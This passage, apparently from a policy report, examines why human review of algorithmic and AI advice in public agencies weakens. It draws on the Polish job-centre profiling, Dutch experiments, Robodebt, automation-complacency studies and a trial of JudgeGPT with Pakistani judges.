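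Clerks could also influence the profile before the program calculated it. A clerk who wanted someone to qualify for training could choose the answers that led to the second profile and then accept the result. The records would show an accepted recommendation, although the clerk had in effect made the decision. Virginia's pretrial officers have a similar incentive to adjust the inputs because, according to Riley, they must justify a formal override to the court in writing. If an agency makes official overrides difficult, its staff may change the inputs more often instead, and its count of overrides would miss those changes.

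Still, for the clerks who simply accepted the answer, the conditions of the job probably explain a good deal:

- **What they knew.** The scoring rules were confidential until a court ordered their release, so the public could not check how an answer affected the profile. The clerk did have the person in front of her, but she had to fit what she heard into the program's categories.
- **How long they had.** The law, as quoted in a judgment of the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, Poland's constitutional court, required a profile immediately after registration. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, add that the job centres were short of staff.
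- **What a change required.** Niklas found that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, and that the software's rules for doing so did not match the legal text.

The government also wanted less variation between clerks. Before the reform, the law gave priority to groups that included about 90% of unemployed people, but fewer than 13% got a place on a programme. Clerks therefore had wide discretion over who benefited. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* notes that officials promoted the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. A clerk who accepted every profile could reasonably have thought she was doing what the ministry wanted.

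Poland is a poor example of gradual erosion because much of the loss of discretion came from the program's design, before clerks began using it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the law with the program and traced the differences largely to political choices that the labour ministry and the employment services made during its development. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, drew on statistics from 100 job centres and recommended a right of appeal. A later government withdrew the system after the constitutional court ruled against it on procedural grounds related to data protection.

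### Three Dutch experiments and a scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed their three Dutch experiments to separate deference to software from deference to advice in general, which is hard to do in field studies. Each participant played a school board member who had to choose one of three teachers to let go. Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow.

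| Experiment | Participants | Let go the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm | The same when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people rejected the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the first two experiments, the differences in how often people followed each source were small enough to be chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

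Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the third result mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to flag benefit applications that seemed to have a high fraud risk, with nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask the family for more information. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021, a few weeks before the third experiment began.

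The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a warning about relying on human review, since a person looked at every flagged application. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. But this finding doesn't show how far the officials deferred to the algorithm. They may have trusted the flag, shared the prejudice behind it, or worked under rules that allowed little leniency.

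Some evidence suggests that the scandal changed the civil servants' answers. About a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. But people who follow the news about algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and the researchers had no comparable survey of civil servants from before the scandal. If publicity did make officials more sceptical, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

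The second and third experiments also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan-sounding surname. Citizens let this teacher go 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a teacher with a typical Dutch name. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, and the gap was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants let the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name go less often than the one with the Dutch name (5.0% compared with 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again think the scandal is the most likely reason, although civil servants answering a panel with government links may also have wanted to appear fair.

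These experiments often reassure people who worry about automation bias, but they leave two gaps. First, participants read that the scores were 95% accurate but learned nothing about the accuracy of the written evaluations, so those who rejected the score may have been making a mistake. Second, the algorithm gave only a number while the competing evidence was in prose, and most participants went with the prose. An LLM also writes prose, so its advice might compete with a human evaluation much more strongly than a score of 4 out of 10 did.

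### Advice that confirms a hunch

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust.

This result fits the Colorado transcripts well, because an officer who follows advice she already agreed with hasn't deferred to it. In both settings, people judged the tool by their own first view. This habit protects against wrong advice that looks wrong, but not when the official shares the tool's error, which is quite likely if the tool was trained on past decisions by similar officials. Selten and colleagues point out that this habit also makes a fair system less likely to correct biased officers, since they would tend to reject the advice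 they most needed.

Tests of reviewers should therefore include some seeded errors that support the answer an experienced official is likely to find plausible, such as a draft that finds an evasive claimant dishonest after leaving out the document that supports him. If all the errors contradict what she expects, she will catch many of them by instinct, and the test will overstate how well the office catches errors.

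### What might explain the differences

| Setting | Information apart from the tool | Time | Standing and experience | What it took to depart from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child welfare | Family history and the new report, discussed before seeing the score | About 12 minutes a report | Caseworkers deciding as a team | Nothing, though a supervisor might object |
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the original records | 25 to 35 minutes a call | Trained staff, some with experience from before the tool | Nothing for most scores; a supervisor's approval for flagged cases |
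| Polish job centres | An interview with fixed answers | Short-staffed offices, with a profile due immediately | Clerks applying a national standard | A change that the rules made difficult |
| Dutch civil servants (experiment) | A written evaluation of each teacher | An online survey with no backlog | Officials from many policy areas | Nothing |

Independent information looks the most important of these. The Allegheny staff could correct a false score because they could see the true history with one click, and the Colorado teams had already discussed the case. But the California caseworkers misled by wrong chatbot suggestions had no citations to check. Having other information is not enough, though, because the Polish clerks also had it from meeting the person they were assessing.

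Time probably matters, but staff don't seem to need much of it. The Colorado teams took about 12 minutes on each report, and they ignored the tool partly because they had finished most of the work before they saw it. Professional standing is a weaker explanation for resistance. Eiermann and colleagues note that judges and police officers have status and protections that caseworkers lack, yet caseworkers resisted their tool about as firmly as judges did.

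The difficulty of overriding a tool seems to matter, but a modest obstacle did not stop people who had good reasons. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, and they got it in a third of flagged cases. Supervisors can also add to the pressure to follow a tool. One Colorado team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score".

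Colorado and Poland also differed in what happened if the official did nothing about the tool's answer, which may be just as important. In Colorado, the team had to decide with or without the score, so if it ignored the score, its own view stood. In Poland, the program's profile became official unless someone changed it. A busy or indifferent official would therefore look independent in Colorado and deferential in Poland, despite being equally careful in both.

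This evidence is suggestive at best, because no study has varied these conditions across agencies and the settings differ in many other ways, including the quality of the tool, the law and the consequences of a mistake. The researchers also collected different kinds of evidence. Eiermann and colleagues recorded conversations, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied wrong scores that had occurred naturally, and Niklas described clerks' habits without measuring how many errors they caught. Staff in Poland might have caught as many errors as staff in Allegheny if someone had tested them the same way.

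The comparison still helps predict where a new system is likely to have trouble. Like the Allegheny staff, a Nevada appeals referee has her own knowledge of the case, since she has heard the witnesses and can open the file. But the draft ruling, like a Polish profile, becomes the decision unless she changes it, so her knowledge will protect claimants only if she uses it before she signs.

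## Why review weakens over time

Officials who know the case, have time to think and can disagree freely seem to resist bad advice fairly well, but an agency can start with those conditions and lose them. The most likely causes are heavier workloads, declining attention, loss of skill, forms that require extra work only from officials who disagree, and more blame for errors made by rejecting advice than for errors made by following it. Most of these can weaken review from the first day, so evidence that one of them weakens review doesn't show that its effect grows over time.

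### Workload

When an official has too many cases, checking the AI's drafts is the easiest part of the job to cut. People would notice if she skipped a hearing, but a draft she signed unread looks the same as one she studied.

The best experimental evidence concerns complacency, which means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They often failed to notice when the system missed a fault, but they monitored the engines well when that was their only task.

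A decision tool can also add to the workload. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, *Ironies of Automation*, cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Likewise, an appeals referee who forms her own view and then thoroughly reviews the tool's draft could take longer than she did without it. A manager who bought the tool to clear a backlog is unlikely to accept that for long.

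These experiments show that people catch fewer errors when they have other work to do at the same time. They lasted only minutes or hours, so they don't show how review changes in a public office as caseloads rise over several years.

### Unequal blame

A referee who signs a wrong draft shares the blame with the tool and whoever bought it, but if she overrides a correct draft, she takes all the blame herself. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance. She then minimises her expected blame by overriding only when she is more than 80% sure that the draft is wrong. If the blame were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

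Bernstein and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had detected the bleed, but only 50% did when the tool had also missed it.

Officials seem to respond to this protection, since Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation protected them but gave them no new information. It is less clear that the pressure to follow a tool grows over time. An override probably becomes harder to defend as the tool builds a good record, but this is an inference. The juror study took only one measurement, and although Kentucky's reform changed bail decisions, those changes don't show how carefully judges read the files.

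### Defaults and forms

Many systems let an official accept a recommendation with a click but require a written reason, or a supervisor's approval, to reject it. Agencies have a sensible motive for this, because the reasons can reveal faults in the tool. But the requirement also makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. If a referee doubts four drafts in a day and each override takes 15 minutes to justify, rejecting all four takes her an hour, while signing them takes almost no time.

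The forms also skew what managers examine, because they give an official's reasons only when she disagrees with the tool. Managers therefore scrutinize her overrides more than the errors she misses.

The evidence for this cause comes mainly from comparing offices that also differed in many other ways, such as the Polish job centres and the Allegheny hotline. A proper test would assign the form at random within one agency.

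A form that takes 15 minutes on the first day takes about as long on the thousandth, so there is no obvious reason for its effect to grow by itself. It would grow if the official became busier or learned that supervisors usually refuse. Asking her to justify acceptances too might help, but Bainbridge warns that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

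### Attention when errors are rare

People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a draft ruling is a different task, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 99 drafts has a similar reason to stop looking early.

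Bainbridge cites older studies of people who, like radar operators, had to watch a source on which very little happens. Even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it, which leaves open who will notice when an alarm fails.

How well people monitor a tool depends on its consistency as well as its accuracy. In the flight simulator experiment, some volunteers used an automatic system with constant reliability, while others used one that alternated between more and less reliable periods. After about 20 minutes, those using the constant system were much worse at noticing failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

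It is partly sensible for officials to pay less attention to a tool that is usually right, since they have other work that needs their attention. But how closely they check the tool depends on its past record, and a change in the law or a software update can make that record out of date overnight.

This is the best-established of the five causes, and its effect should grow as tools improve. But the experiments tracked attention over a session rather than a career, and most involved screens and images. We don't yet know how quickly a caseworker's attention to written drafts declines, or whether a good night's sleep restores it.

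### Loss of skill

An official who rarely decides a case from scratch may lose the ability to tell when a draft is wrong. Bainbridge describes how this happens to control room operators. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. That operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than average.

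The problem may be worse for the next generation. Operators develop a working knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits could not be expected to have. A benefits office could be in the same position for a decade without knowing it, because its reviewers would still perform well if they had learned to read raw files before the tool arrived. The weakness would emerge as those reviewers retired.

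The most direct field evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they used the tool for some examinations but not others, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

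That is a large drop for such a short period, but the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the tool was off.

Evidence from public offices is much thinner. Iriss, a Scottish social services charity, reports on three workshops in which 16 justice social workers tried ChatGPT on fictional cases. One worried that a newer worker might use it "as a bit more of a crutch". This is a plausible concern from someone who knows the job, but the workshops can't show whether it is right. In Allegheny, staff hired after the tool arrived followed its scores more closely, but researchers found no sign that they were worse at compensating for its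 errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire them. Much of the research it cites concerns other kinds of work. For example, there is initial evidence that people who write essays with an LLM show less connectivity between brain regions. That is far from showing that an official can no longer recognise a bad ruling.

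### Why better tools make checking harder to justify

Even if reviewers stay skilled and attentive, their work appears less worthwhile as the tool improves. The staff time needed to catch one error is:

minutes per caught error = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × probability of catching an error)

If a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the cost for different tools is:

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Errors caught | Total checking time | Minutes per caught error |
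|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 10,000 minutes | 125 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 10,000 minutes | 1,250 |
| 1%, with the catch rate down to 50% | 10 | 5 | 10,000 minutes | 2,000 |

The reviewers work just as hard in each row. With the better tool, catching one error takes nearly 21 hours of review instead of about two, and if rarer errors also make the reviewers less attentive, it takes over 33. The calculation leaves out errors that the reviewers introduce, which can easily outnumber the ones they catch when a tool is this accurate.

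Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it isn't clear how it can determine which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is less hopeless for a referee who has information the tool lacks, such as how a witness behaved, and confirming that a document is missing is easier than writing the whole ruling. But a tired official who works only from the tool's summary is close to the position Bainbridge describes.

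A manager who sees these figures could reasonably stop the checks in some kinds of work. The formula gives the cost of catching an error, but the agency has to decide whether catching it is worth that much. If staff time costs a dollar a minute, catching an error with the better tool costs $1,250, which is too much to spend on correcting a $200 overpayment but very little to spend on stopping an official from closing a referral about a carer who goes on to hurt someone.

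The average error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If a tool handles 10,000 claims with a 1% error rate, and 80 of its 100 errors affect the 400 claimants with irregular work, one in five of those claimants gets a wrong decision. Checking their claims takes about 63 minutes per error caught, compared with about 6,000 minutes for everyone else's. An agency that abolished the check because of the 1% average would abandon the group that badly needed it and whose errors took far less time to catch. The same people may also suffer the error again each time they claim.

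An agency also needs some checks to know its error rate. If it stops checking when the rate is 1%, it may keep quoting that figure long after it is no longer true.

### The organisational loop

These pressures can reinforce one another through budgets and targets. A tool produces drafts faster, so managers expect more decisions from each official. To meet the target, officials spend less time on each review and find fewer errors. Managers see few overrides, conclude that the tool is accurate, and cut the number of reviewers, which leaves those who remain with even less time for each review.

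Suppose ten reviewers each check 20 drafts a day, spending 20 minutes on each. The tool is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so they override 4% of drafts and miss two errors a day across the office. Management then doubles the target to 40 drafts, which leaves 10 minutes for each. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the office misses 12 errors a day instead of two. The override rate falls to 2%, which looks as if the tool's error rate has halved, although it is still 5%.

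This can happen even when everyone is diligent and honest. Each manager acts on a plausible reading of the available figures, but few agencies collect the error-catch rate, which would correct that reading. Managers would break the loop if they measured that rate or set aside some of the saved time for review.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agency removed a human check to save money. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

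For years, the department had compared its records with tax data. When a person's declared income didn't match what employers had reported, a compliance officer could review the case. Officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. The department might demand repayment only after this review.

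Under Robodebt, the system sent the person a letter about the discrepancy. If she did not explain it online, the system spread her reported earnings evenly over the period her employer had given, often a whole financial year, and calculated a debt from the result. This method gives the wrong fortnightly income when earnings vary. For example, a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job has an annual income of A$26,000. Averaging turns that into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported earning nothing and received benefits. An officer could have cleared up the error with a phone call.

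The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission found that reducing human involvement was "critical" to the predicted savings. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so averaging was likely to decide most cases. The department launched the full system in September 2016 anyway, without properly evaluating the pilots. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

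By late January 2017, the department had based debts on averaging for 99,404 recipients, 76% of the people in the online system. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during this phase.

Targets then gave managers a reason to disregard evidence that the scheme was failing. Extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show that managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A wrong debt improved both figures. One Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. A media statement called the claims incorrect, but the Royal Commission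 took the later introduction of a manual check as tacit confirmation that some staff concerns were valid. The department's general manager for customer compliance testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022).

Averaging was also unlawful, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.75 billion in debts. Murray and colleagues put the net cost of the scheme at A$565 million. The scheme still needed staff, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

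Robodebt is strong evidence that savings targets can lead an agency to remove a check and ignore warnings about the result. It is poor evidence of gradual erosion, because the department's original design already excluded the officers. Some of what followed was also deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated. An agency that treats every loss of human review as gradual will overlook cases where someone chose it.

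### When the cuts come first

Institutions can also give up review because they have already cut staff. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to Will (2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*), Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

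Rojas said AI agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". Rojas would let them run without a person only in an agency that had a very good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The agency would also have to monitor its networks and tools continuously. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop.

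Rojas was speaking about IT and security, where access controls can limit the damage an agent does. Those controls would do much less to protect someone whose benefit claim an agent wrongly refused while acting within its permissions. The remark was one official's opinion and doesn't establish that the department has abandoned review, but it is an unusually frank statement of the last step in the loop. Rojas argued for less review because the department could no longer keep it up, which doesn't show that the tools no longer needed it.

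### Which links researchers have measured over time

| Link | Best evidence | Measured over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier workload leads to fewer caught errors | Flight simulator experiments | Only within sessions |
| Unequal blame discourages overrides | Mock jurors; Kentucky bail decisions | Bail decisions before and after the reform, but not the quality of review |
| Override forms discourage overrides | Comparisons between offices | No |
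| Rare errors reduce attention | Visual search and monitoring experiments | Over minutes or hours |
| Using the tool reduces skill | Polish colonoscopy centres | Over about six months |
| Savings targets displace human checks | Robodebt | Over several years, through documents and testimony |
| Few overrides lead managers to cut reviewers | A plausible inference | No |

The table supports the separate causes better than the full loop, which is still a hypothesis. No study described here follows one office as a faster tool leads to higher targets, shorter reviews, and then a cut in staff. At least one link, from few overrides to fewer reviewers, is only an inference. The two middle links, from shorter review to fewer caught errors and from few overrides to confidence in the tool, would be fairly easy to study, because an agency already holds most of the records and could plant errors for reviewers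 to catch.

### Forces that push the other way

Scandal can reverse the usual pattern of blame. After the Dutch childcare benefits affair, following an algorithm may have seemed the riskier choice to civil servants, which could explain why so few of them followed it in the experiment described earlier. But this effect can take a long time. By January 2017, press coverage of Robodebt's wrong debts was intense, and the department paused the scheme's online system to improve it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system met legal requirements, and the system resumed. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of the scheme's reviews took place after early 2017.

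Professional pride can also help keep review from weakening. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators wanted to keep their skill and the status that came with it. Such pride can preserve people's ability to take over from a machine, but it can also lead them to reject a machine that does the job better.

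Reviewers who take pride in their work may still lack the power to change a system. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw Robodebt's flaws in her daily work and warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that managers set up proper processes for reviewing and responding to what frontline staff tell them.

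Visible errors probably do the most to keep reviewers alert from day to day. Virginia's judges relied less on a weak risk score over the years, and the simulator volunteers watched more closely when the automatic system had periods of poor performance. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a system that compensates smoothly for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it.

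Errors in written AI advice tend to be hard to notice, since a wrong paragraph can read as well as a right one. Some still stand out, such as an invented court case that a clerk can't find in any database. Developers have good reason to eliminate those first, and doing so will help users. But if the remaining errors are mostly omissions, which reviewers are least likely to find, reviewers will no longer see the mistakes that reminded them to check.

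## Choosing the AI's tasks, the order of work and the training

An agency can't count on obvious mistakes to keep its reviewers alert, so it has to build checking into the work. It can choose which tasks the AI does and train officials to use it only for those. It can also decide when officials see the AI's answer and what the screen shows with it. Researchers have run experiments on all these choices, but mostly with doctors, students and members of the public.

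### Tasks that are quicker to check than to do

AI seems to help reviewers most when checking its answer takes less time than finding one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a contest. Court staff must first verify more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% should have had a smaller award.

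Their AI tool reads the file, which averages 55 pages. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. The tool helped most when reviewers had to search the file for a date, a balance or an address. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the company sued in time, rose from 78% to 88%. Accuracy hardly changed (90% to 91%) on whether the company was asking for more than it had originally claimed, which a reviewer can check by comparing two documents.

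AI tools are less dependable when they have to weigh facts. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, a study at a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could track progress on a case but missed the cases that depended on a social worker's discretion, where staff most wanted help. Good average results can hide this weakness. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations looked better overall, but the advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organs.

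An agency should therefore test a tool on difficult cases before using it for them. Nevada's tool might reliably find the testimony about why a worker quit but still be bad at judging whether she had good cause.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges that tested whether training can steer officials towards using AI for suitable tasks. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial courts that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It answers judges' questions by searching about 129,000 rulings and statutes, and its footnotes open the passages it used. The researchers randomly assigned the judges, who had volunteered and made up about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups.

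| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Estimated prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Six lectures on technology and law | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Six lectures on technology and law | None |

The targeted course ran for three weeks, with 90-minute evening lectures by video, home assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's references against the sources. They also learned that the tool is especially likely to give invented answers to open legal questions, which are not tied to a particular statute or precedent.

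In nearly 60% of all prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already made the decision and wanted the AI to write or format something. Another fifth were substantive delegation, in which the judge asked the AI to assess the right outcome or supply the reasoning. For instance, one judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

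Compared with general training, the targeted course led judges to use AI more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions. It also seems to have increased the share of prompts written after the judge had already decided. This is encouraging evidence that a few hours of practical teaching can change what officials ask AI to do. However, summarising is less safe than the course suggested, because a summary can leave out something important.

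Mehmood and colleagues do not report that substantive delegation fell. Even if it stayed the same share of prompts, the amount probably grew, because judges with targeted training used the tool much more. If a fifth of prompts were delegation in both groups, each judge with targeted training would have delegated about 42 times and each judge with general training about five. The study gives the shares only for the whole period, so it can't show whether judges delegated more as they got used to the tool.

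In a district with median exposure, where about a fifth of the judges took the targeted course in March 2024, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of an average district's total. Appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly from their average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. In a smaller set of opinions that judges submitted themselves, an LLM grader rated the later opinion better than the earlier one 59% of the time for judges with targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group.

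The 6.3% figure comes from comparing districts in 2024 by the share of their judges who started the targeted course that March, 487 in all. It leaves out another 492 judges who took the course that autumn. The general-training and control groups did not start until February 2025, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having the tool. The figure is also surprisingly large. If the judges who started in March produced the whole gain themselves, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases, although judges with targeted training logged in only about one and a half times a week on average. The study's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges trained in a district, an impossible value. That may be a labelling mistake, but it is a reason to wait for the 2025 court records before relying on the exact number.

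Steady appeals also don't show that the decisions were right. A wrong decision counts as a success by this measure if the loser can't afford to appeal, and it will take years to learn how many appeals succeed. The researchers planted no errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so nobody knows how many wrong ones the judges accepted. They also built the tool they evaluated, and one of them taught the course. The tool is now dated, though. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that newer models make fewer things up, so judges using one might do better.

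### What training leaves undone

The evidence that training teaches officials to recognise an AI tool's wrong answers is weaker than the evidence that it teaches them which tasks to give the tool. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, physicians who saw faulty ChatGPT advice did significantly worse than those who saw sound advice, although both groups had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop faulty advice from harming the physicians' performance.

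Long experience in the job doesn't stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Most real tools have a much lower error rate, but officials also have longer to come to trust them.

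A course like Pakistan's takes nine hours of lectures per official, plus the assignments. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on steering people away from risky uses. An agency that also wants officials to catch errors will probably have to change how they work on each case.

### When officials see the advice

An official can record her own view before seeing the AI's advice, see the advice at once, or ask for it when she wants it. In the best-known comparison, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

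Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure. Three other groups used designs meant to make them think. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and the third had to click a button to see it. Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. The people who benefited most were those who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

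This was an early test with lay people and an easy task. In a more recent experiment, *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 members of the public an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order, and asked for their opinion after each. The summary swayed people more when they read it first. The reviews had a similar influence in either position and could shift an opinion people had already formed from the summary. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, even where the summary had influenced them more.

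If officials behave the same way, they should read the file before the summary. But someone who has read the file has little need for a summary, so most of the time savings are lost. As a compromise, officials could first read the one or two documents that usually decide the case, such as the claimant's own statement, and use the summary for the rest.

Tests with professionals suggest that forming a view first helps them keep it, but they do not establish how much it helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists using AI help gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as the estimates they had made independently. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, and more experienced practitioners tended to trust their own judgment more. Giving good advice roughly equal weight can be rational, so this is not necessarily overreliance, but it means that forming an independent view first does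 not stop the AI from influencing the final one.

Few of these tests vary whether people decide before or after they see the AI's advice. In *Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), junior anaesthetists made an initial decision before they consulted an AI model, but they were compared with juniors who had no AI, so the study can't show what deciding first added. The Colorado child welfare teams described earlier also formed a view before they opened the risk score, and they rarely changed it afterwards. Officials who decide first may therefore hold on to their mistakes as well as their good judgments.

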